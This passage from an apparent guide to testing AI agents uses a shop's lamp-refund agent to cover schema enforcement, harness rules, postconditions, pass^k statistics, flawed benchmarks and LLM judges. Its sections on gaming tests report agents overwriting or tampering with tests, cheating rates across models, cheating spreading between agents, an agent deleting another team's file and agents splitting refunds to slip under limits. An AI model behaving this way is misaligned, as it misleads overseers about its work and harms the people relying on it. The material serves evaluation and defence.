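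OpenAI and Google accepted fewer schemas than the open-source engines did, but their outputs almost always complied with the schemas they accepted. The open-source engines failed more often. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, as the test allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the output. The open-source engines also ran with a model of only 1 billion parameters, so their coverage isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's and Google's.

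An engine can fail by allowing invalid output as well as by rejecting a schema. In a separate test suite covering 45 JSON Schema features, XGrammar allowed invalid JSON in at least one test for 38 features, while Guidance did so for one. A harness that relies on constrained decoding should therefore still run an ordinary validator on the result, which takes almost no compute.

Speed varied just as widely. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the function-call schemas, each token took 15.4 milliseconds without constraints, about 30 with Llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance is faster than unconstrained generation because it can insert text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model. Outlines also took about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. These figures are for versions from early 2025, and the ranking may have changed.

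An output can comply with its schema and still contain wrong values, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores both compliance and the accuracy of the values.

### What the providers guarantee

The main model providers now offer constrained decoding as a setting, often called strict mode. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool's name is valid and its arguments match the schema. A booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers will get `2`, never `"2"` or `"two"`. OpenAI makes the same promise for function arguments if the schema uses only supported features. Google promises in its documentation that output will follow a supplied schema, at least for final answers.

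Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each support a different subset of JSON Schema. The details below come from their documents, each titled *Structured outputs*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Supported |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, but a field may be null | Supported |
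| Size limits | 20 strict tools; 16 fields with alternative types | 5,000 fields; 10 levels of nesting | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

The shop's schema would work unchanged with OpenAI, but Anthropic would return an error because of the two minimums. The shop would have to drop the minimums and check the amount in its own code. If a field has only a few possible values, the schema can list them instead, as Anthropic's example does for the number of passengers in a flight search, from 1 to 10.

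Despite these guarantees, output from both Anthropic and OpenAI may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit. Anthropic returns refusals with status code 200, so a harness that checks only the status code will treat them as successes. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3", with no error. A harness should check the stop reason before parsing the output, and ignore case when comparing values.

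OpenAI still offers an older setting, JSON mode, which ensures only that the output is valid JSON. All six refund calls above are valid JSON, including the three that the validator rejects. When strict mode isn't available, OpenAI recommends using a validation library and possibly retries. Google tells developers to validate values even when they use a schema, and to handle outputs that match the schema but are wrong.

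### Whether a required format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, started a dispute about whether strict output formats harm a model's reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's result as a 10 to 30 percent loss in reasoning performance under such formats. One proposed cause is the order of the fields. A model works out its answer partly by writing intermediate steps, and a format that puts the answer first forces it to answer before it has written any.

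Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied the same year that the loss came from poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. dottxt has an interest in defending constrained decoding, but later experiments have partly supported Kurt. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with a field for reasoning placed before the answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1 percent without constraints and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with them, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, accuracy with constraints was equal to or slightly higher than accuracy without them.

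The original loss still had two possible causes, the request for a format and the masking of tokens. Lee and colleagues separated them by giving models the same questions with no format, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with that prompt plus constrained decoding. Averaged over six open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5 percent with no format, 57.3 percent with the request, and 55.7 percent with the request and the mask. The request therefore lowered accuracy by about four points, and adding the mask lowered it by less than two more. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but did not make the answers more accurate.

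Most of the newer commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than without any format. GPT-5.4-nano also handled JSON well, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when an engine enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Lee and colleagues think the model's training for structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to other formats.

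Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models in October 2026 and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and output format. Lee and colleagues measured a small loss from masking, but they scored answers differently. They tried to recover the answer even from a badly formatted output, because they wanted to measure reasoning alone, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it. Under the stricter scoring, masking gains points just by making answers readable, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The stricter scoring is also more realistic for tool calls, since a refund call fails if the payment service can't parse it.

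Current evidence suggests that the token mask itself does little harm to reasoning, while asking for a format does some harm in smaller open models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the burden is greatest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because following the schema takes a larger share of their capacity, and that the worrying result is a wrong answer in a valid schema. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their findings to function calls, where a schema can express what counts as correct. A refund call is also only a few tokens long, and most of the reasoning comes before it. The risk is greater when a team asks for a long analysis inside a JSON object.

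The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got worse in 2, but this used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. Anthropic's strict mode already works this way when thinking is on, because it leaves the thinking unconstrained.

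A reasoning field can only improve the answer if the model generates it first, so teams that use one need to check the provider's field order. OpenAI follows the order of the schema. Google's models have done the same since Gemini 2.5, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic generates required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. It also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

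### Rules checked before the call runs

In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the most consistent gains came from constraints based on some knowledge of the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, limiting the answer to exactly four letters corrected some wrong answers. The shop has much better knowledge of the answer, because its database records what the customer bought.

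OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows, and uses a refund as its example. If the application already has the order number, the refund function shouldn't ask the model for it. The shop can go further and build the schema afresh for each run. The harness takes the order number from the earlier lookup and the amount from the price list, and asks the model only for the item:

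```
"item": {"type": "string", "enum": ["1", "2", "unclear"]}
```

The model can no longer refund 4,000 euros or name a third lamp. This works only when the harness knows the order in advance, however. Other mistakes depend on facts that change or on the shop's policy, and for these the harness needs rules of its own, which it checks before it carries out the call. For the original call with three arguments, the rules might be:

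| Rule | What the code consults | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the customer in this conversation | Order database | A refund from someone else's order |
| The amount equals the price of the item | Order database | 65 euros for the 40-euro lamp |
| The shop delivered the order at most 30 days ago | Delivery record and today's date | A refund outside the policy |
| No refund exists for this item | Payment records | A second refund after a timeout |
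| The amount is at most 50 euros, or a manager has approved it | Approval system | The 65-euro refund without approval |

JSON Schema can express a few rules that connect fields, such as requiring an approval number for amounts above 50 euros. None of the three providers lists such if-then rules among the features its strict mode supports, so in practice they belong in the harness too. Checks that require looking up a price also belong there, because JSON Schema cannot do the lookup.

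Code that checks a rule should get its evidence from a source other than the model's output. If a refund call had a field called `approved`, the model could write `true` even if no manager had approved the refund. The code should look up the approval in the system where managers record it and confirm that it covers the item and amount being refunded.

The check and the payment also have to happen together. If two runs check at the same moment, both will find no earlier refund and both will pay. Payment services commonly prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If the harness labels the refund `7312-item-1`, the service carries out the first request with that label and ignores any repeat. The harness must build the label from the order and the item, because the service would treat a retry with a new label as a new refund.

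Limits need similar care, because an agent that can't refund 65 euros in one call might try 50 and then 15, neither of which exceeds the limit. The rule that the amount must equal the price prevents this for the lamps, but a shop that allows partial refunds would have to apply the limit to the total refunded for each item.

When the harness rejects a call, an error message such as "this item is not part of the order" helps the agent correct its mistake. But a message such as "refunds above 50 euros need approval" could prompt the agent to look for an amount that passes, much as a missing-field error can prompt a guess. The harness can return errors of form to the model for a retry, but when a call breaks a policy limit, it is safer to send the case to a manager than to let the model try again.

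The agent can still refund the wrong lamp under these rules. If the 65-euro lamp broke and the agent refunds the other one, the call passes every rule in the table. The code has no record of which lamp broke, so the agent has to ask the customer before it issues the refund.

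## Testing whether the task was done

Suppose the agent asks which lamp broke, and the customer says it was the 40-euro one. The shop should now refund 40 euros for item 1 of order 7312, once, and change nothing else. A program can check this against the payment records after the run. It couldn't have done so before the customer answered, because only the customer knew which lamp had broken.

### Who supplies the right answer

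In software testing, an oracle is a source of the right answer, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. Without an oracle, a test can show that a program ran, but not that its result was right. For an agent, the right result depends on what somebody wanted, which they have rarely written down in full.

Benchmark designers write the correct answers in advance, which takes a lot of work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 165 customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Each customer's instructions had to lead to exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions left out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, and no single end state would be right. The researchers therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity they found and tried again.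 They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected all those with few or no successes.

A shop can't do this for a request it receives for the first time, but it can assemble the answer from several sources. The customer can identify the lamp, the order database contains its price, and the policy determines whether the refund needs approval.

Open tasks are harder to test because nobody can write down the correct answer beforehand. If the shop asks an agent why refunds rose in March, a program can check parts of the result, such as whether the totals match the payment records and cover the whole month. People or a judge model have to grade the explanation.

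### Postconditions for the lamp refund

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the world after the run. Testing with postconditions takes four steps:

1. Before the agent acts, turn the request into postconditions. On a live refund, the harness can do this as soon as the customer has confirmed the item.
2. After the run, read the authoritative state, meaning the records of the system that actually moves the money.
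3. Compare everything else with a snapshot from before the run.
4. Keep the postconditions, the code that checks them and the records it reads where the agent can't change them.

For the lamp, they might be:

```
Request: refund item 1 of order 7312 for customer C-204

P1  The payment service has exactly one refund for order 7312.
P2  That refund is for item 1.
P3  Its amount is 40.00 euros.
P4  It goes to the card that paid for the order.
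P5  Its status is "accepted" or "paid".
P6  Nothing else has changed, apart from log entries, the
    conversation and the refund mark on item 1.
```

If the payment service rejects a malformed call, no refund exists and P1 fails. P1 also fails if a retry pays twice, or if the agent promises a refund and never issues it. A refund for the other lamp violates P2 and P3. If the 65-euro lamp had been the broken one, the shop would need another postcondition requiring a manager's approval for that item and amount, with an earlier timestamp than the refund.

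P5 allows two values because money can take days to reach a card. A check that required "paid" one second after the run would reject correct refunds. But an accepted refund can still fail at the bank, so the shop should run the check again later.

P6 is the hardest to apply to a live system, where other customers' orders change while the agent is working. In a test copy of the database, only the agent changes anything, so the shop can compare the whole database. In production, the shop can compare the records for this customer and order, and search the write logs for anything else the agent's credentials changed during the run.

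Postconditions describe only the end of a run, so they can miss a violation along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might pass their benchmark even if it returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids. To catch that, the shop has to check the trace for a confirmation before the `issue_refund` span.

### Comparing end states

τ-bench checks all the data at once. Each task has a list of the correct database writes, which the agent never sees, and sometimes a list of facts the customer must hear. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The correct run makes a single write, the return of the bottle. The score is a product:

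```
r = r_action × r_output
```

Here `r_action` is 1 if the final database is identical to the target database, and `r_output` is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required information, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each is 0 otherwise. The agent can look up anything and hold the conversation in any order, because neither affects the database.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability because the comparison leaves no room for subjective judgement. Later benchmarks use the same method with more complicated tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also operate the system. In UI-TAU Bench, from *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the agent builds a form for the customer to fill in, but the final database must still match exactly. The same paper lists AppWorld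 as using separate tests for task completion and unintended changes. Separate tests are probably easier to write when a task has several acceptable end states.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for comparing the state after a run with a target state. The target should include every end state that a successful run could reach. The comparison should cover data that ought to stay the same as well as data that ought to change. The target should also be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by accident.

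τ-bench breaks the rule about accidents. In 38 percent of its airline tasks and 6 percent of its retail tasks, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all passes every one of them. It scores 38 percent on the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35 percent or so that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. The shop would have the same problem with refund requests that arrive after 30 days, since an agent that crashed would leave exactly the right payment records. For these requests, the test should also require a reply that refuses the refund and gives the reason.

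### Success every time: pass^k

A single passing run shows that an agent can do a task, but customers need it to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)
```

C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*c*,*k*) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. The estimate is therefore the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that are free of failures. For 18 successes in 20 runs:

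```
pass^1 = 18 / 20          = 0.90
pass^4 = 3060 / 4845      = 0.63
pass^8 = 43758 / 125970   = 0.35
```

Computing 0.9⁴ gives 0.66. This method gives slightly high results on average because 0.90 is itself an estimate, and an overestimate raises the fourth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In the example pass@4 is 1, because any four runs include at least two successes. This measure makes sense for a programmer who can generate four patches and keep one that works, but not for a shop handling refunds, since it can't issue four and keep the best one.

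On the retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61 percent and a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If it had a 61 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time (0.61⁸). The measured pass^8 is much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. To find the kinds of request that usually fail and send them to a person, a team has to compute pass^k for each task before averaging.

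### How many runs an acceptance decision needs

Suppose the shop tries the agent on 60 test refunds and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 passes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

So 60 perfect runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4.9 percent. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would be 490 failures. Stricter limits need many more runs, and more again if the shop is willing to accept an agent that fails once during the test:

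| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At 9.6 seconds per run, 299 refunds take about 48 minutes one after another, and 2,995 take about eight hours. Preparing that many different orders with known right answers takes longer. The orders have to differ because repeating the lamp request 299 times would measure the failure rate on that request alone. If the team changes the agent after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different agent.

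A shadow test gets realistic requests by sending copies of live ones to a new version of the agent, while customers see only the current version's replies. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* places this test above unit, integration and end-to-end tests. The shop has to pay to run both versions. It also has to give the new one a substitute refund tool that records calls without issuing refunds, so the payment records can't serve as the oracle.

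### Tests that are too weak

All these calculations assume that a pass means success. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws that undermine this assumption. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, searched the database log for a certain command but didn't check whether the database had executed it, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percent. The shop would make the same mistake if it searched its traces for `issue_refund` without checking the payment records.

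The best evidence on how often work passes its tests but is still unacceptable comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch passes if the project's tests for that issue succeed and no others break. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

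That estimate already allows for disagreement among reviewers. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or project standards, which the tests did not cover. Other rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the issue, which the tests should have caught.

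METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be different for current models. The 68 percent means that experts who know a project well would have sent back about a third of the work the project had already accepted, which makes it difficult to say what the right answer was.

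### Tests that are wrong

A test can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

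In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description came from a single bug report, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

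OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30 percent of these tasks are also broken. Checking the tests took 1,430 reviews by engineers, because software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks under human supervision. The agent investigation put the share of broken tasks in the benchmark at 27.4 percent, and the engineers put it at 34.1 percent. The results differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which were the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1 percent according to the agent investigation.

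Correct tests can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. The shop's postconditions would also go out of date if the payment service renamed its "accepted" status.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

*The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app built mostly with Claude Code, which also wrote its more than 150 end-to-end tests. The tests passed, but features kept failing. When users said they were going to a concert, the app was supposed to save this and announce it in their friends' feed. It saved the attendance, but for some concerts the announcement failed and the code suppressed the error. The test missed the failure because it checked only that the attendance button was on the page and didn't open the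 feed.

According to Meiklejohn, the agent writes the test after it finishes a feature, so the test covers what the agent built and leaves out what the user wanted. Similarly, an agent that misread the lamp request and believed item 2 was broken would write a test that expects a refund for item 2, and the test would pass. A second agent could write better tests if it worked only from the request, without seeing the code, though it might still misread the request in the same way.

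Meiklejohn now prefers to watch a recording of the agent using the finished feature. He still needs automated tests to show that nothing else broke, because a recording shows only that one feature works at that moment. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison also has agents try out the running software, and he turns any problem they find into a permanent test. He built a tool that runs each command and saves its actual output, partly so that an agent can't write in the result it was supposed to get.

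### Tests that agents game

If an agent can access the tests, it can make them pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The benchmark SWE-Lancer stored its tests where agents could overwrite them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 percent without solving any of the tasks.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop and report faulty tests. No solution that followed the description could pass, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and on 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles altered in the same way.

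Instructions strongly affected cheating on the puzzles. In a version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under the loosest prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt helped much less, reducing GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person helped more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Averaged across models, letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised honest success from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating from 33 to 38 percent.

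Those models are now more than a year old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models, most of them newer. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some figures in the table come directly from the tracker, and others come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reported them from the tracker.

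| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than tampering with tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The samples are small, with five runs per variant, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Grok 4.7 but not from Gemini 4 Neon.

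Cheating rates also depend on what the agents read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent did even when a reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Teams whose agents share a record of earlier work should therefore remove cheating solutions from it, not just mark them as rejected.

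Measured rates may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in recorded runs and treats its counts as lower bounds, since the model can miss cases. Outside benchmarks, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and a classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how common the behaviour is.

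### Stronger tests and what they cost

**Hidden tests.** In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but honest performance fell too. One likely reason is that tests contain information the task description lacks, like the name `get_annotation`. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent the complete refund policy and hiding only the test cases. An agent that needs to see the tests can have read-only access. In the experiments, this restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but some still cheated in other ways.

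The main drawback of hidden tests is having to replace them once they are no longer secret. SWE-bench's tests were hidden during each run, but the tasks and their solutions were public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. Agents can also find answers during a run, which NIST calls solution contamination. A private test set lasts longer, but each time a team adjusts its agent to fix a failure on that set, the results become a little less informative about how the agent will handle new requests.

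**Property-based tests** check a general rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to write the right answer for each one. The shop could generate thousands of orders and check that no item's refunds total more than its price. It could also phrase the same request in ten ways and check that the payment records match.

The results depend on how varied the inputs are. KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, compares each program with a reference version on random numbers, without varying the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Ordinary code runs in milliseconds, so it can be tested on many generated inputs. An agent needs a full run for each input, so it makes sense to test the harness on thousands of inputs and the complete agent on a few hundred.

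**Mutation testing.** This method tests the tests. In its usual form, a tool makes small changes to a correct program, and the tests should fail on each changed version. The shop can do the same with end states, by preparing six wrong outcomes of the lamp request and counting how many a test rejects. The table compares P1 to P6 with a simpler test, "a refund of 40 euros exists for order 7312":

| Wrong end state | Simple test | P1 to P6 |
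|---|---|---|
| No refund | Rejects | Reject (P1) |
| Two refunds of 40 euros for item 1 | Accepts | Reject (P1) |
| 65 euros for item 2 | Rejects | Reject (P2, P3) |
| 40 euros, recorded against item 2 | Accepts | Reject (P2) |
| 40 euros to a different card | Accepts | Reject (P4) |
| Correct refund, but the customer's address has changed | Accepts | Reject (P6) |

The simple test catches two of the six. The exercise should also include a correct end state, to check that the test accepts it.

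Even a crude version of this finds real faults. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered SWE-bench tests against the original fix and an empty patch, both of which should have failed. At least one of them passed in 8.8 percent of the tests with a changed result and 3.4 percent of those with a contradiction, and the researchers discarded those tests. An agent that does nothing is equivalent to an empty patch, and trying one on τ-bench would have exposed the problem with its airline tasks. For end states like those in the table, the method takes a few minutes of work and almost no computing. Large programs need much more of both, because the whole test suite has to run once for every change, and someone has to identify the changes that don't affect the program's behaviour.

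**Formal proof.** A test covers the cases that someone ran, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Suppose every refund has to pass through a gateway. Let paid(*i*) be the total refunded so far for item *i*. The gateway allows a further refund of *a* euros, where *a* is positive, only if:

```
paid(i) + a ≤ price(i)
```

The total paid(*i*) starts at 0, which is no more than the price. An allowed refund keeps the total at or below the price, and a blocked one doesn't change it. By induction, the total never exceeds the price, however many calls the agent makes and whatever they contain. With testing alone, the shop would need 2,995 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

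A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof, can confirm an argument like this for the gateway's real code. An AI model can write the proof, because the proof assistant rejects any faulty step. But a person still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. If an agent proves only that refunds never exceed the value of the whole order, the shop could still refund 105 euros for a 40-euro lamp.

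The proof also assumes that the check and the payment happen together, that the payment service behaves as documented, and that no refund can bypass the gateway. The shop has to revise the proof when the code changes. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed uses proof to grade agents, so there is little evidence on how well it works as an acceptance test. Proof suits the small, fixed parts of a system, such as a spending limit, but a proof about the gateway cannot establish that the 40-euro lamp is the broken one.

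## Judging outcomes that no exact test covers

After the refund, the agent writes to the customer. The payment records can confirm that 40 euros went out, but they can't show whether the message has the right tone for someone whose lamp arrived broken. The report on why refunds rose in March can't be checked against a single right answer either, because many different explanations could be acceptable. For results like these, a team needs people or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. A judge model is cheap enough to run on every reply, but it makes mistakes, so the team has to measure how often it is wrong before relying on its verdicts.

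### Setting up a judge

The judge's prompt contains the original request, the output to grade, some evidence to compare it with, and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Asking for a mark out of ten leaves the judge to decide what counts. *Autorubric* (2026) splits the question into yes-or-no criteria and judges each one separately. The possible verdicts are "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", and each needs a sentence or two citing evidence. In a test on research reports, each question had about 14 criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. For the refund report, a short rubric might give:

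| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies which products account for the rise | 3 | Met |
| Supports each cause with figures | 3 | Met |
| Considers whether sales rose as well | 2 | Unmet |
| Agrees with the warehouse staff's notes | 1 | Cannot assess |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of those the judge could assess, here 6/8 = 0.75. The last verdict shows that the judge didn't have the staff's notes. If it could only have answered "yes" or "no", it would have had to guess.

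Finer scoring scales don't necessarily help. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric decisions, and chose a two-way score over a three-way one. Quotations given as evidence also need checking. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, had three language models classify research papers and quote the sentence behind each decision. Between 8 and 10 percent of the quotations did not appear in the paper. A program can search the paper for each quotation, which takes almost no compute.

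A judge can grade a single output or compare two and pick the better one. Comparison is useful for choosing between two versions of the agent. It can't show whether a reply is good enough to send, because the better of two replies may still be bad.

### The final output or the whole run

The evidence a judge is given limits what it can find. In the simulated support desk described earlier, Mohammadi gave a judge only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The judge could not tell these faulty runs from clean versions of the same runs, because the text it read was identical. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of both, depending on the kind of fault.

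When the judge got the whole run and an instruction to check each step, it flagged every one of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. The judge was a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, so current large models may do better. Still, asking about the steps and the reply in separate calls is probably safer.

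The same experiment shows how to test a judge before using it. The team introduced one fault into each correct run and compared how often the judge flagged the original and faulty versions. An even smaller judge caught 99 percent of the faults, but only because it flagged nearly every run, whether or not it contained a fault.

*BabelJudge* (2026) lists additional problems with judging whole runs: judges may prefer longer runs, miss calls to tools that don't exist, and miss wrong arguments. Ordinary code can catch calls to undefined tools and many of the wrong arguments before a judge reads the run.

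### Known biases

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues gave four LLM judges pairs of news summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, so the order decided the result. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. These order effects fell by 44 to 65 percent when the judges could answer "equal" and had to work through the criteria before giving a verdict. The bias also varies by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

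Length also matters. When summary length wasn't controlled, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons with a consistent or forced winner. After Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the slightly longer one won 57 percent. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they can contain more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

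Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed the bias, with and without a rubric, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study, so the effect may depend on the task. Using a judge from a different provider than the agent's is a simple precaution.

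A judge may change its verdict when it runs again, even with fixed settings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found roughly a 40-fold difference in stability between judges.

Using several judges and rewriting the rubric wherever they disagree may not bring their judgments closer to those of human experts, because judges can agree by making the same mistake. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five judges from three providers. The rewritten rubric noticeably increased agreement among the judges on one of three datasets, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change on any of them.

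### When the evidence of success lies elsewhere

Some errors come from missing information, which a better judge can't supply. In July 2026, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each edit, one of three checks decided whether to keep it:

- **Self-evaluation** kept any edit that the agent reported as an improvement.
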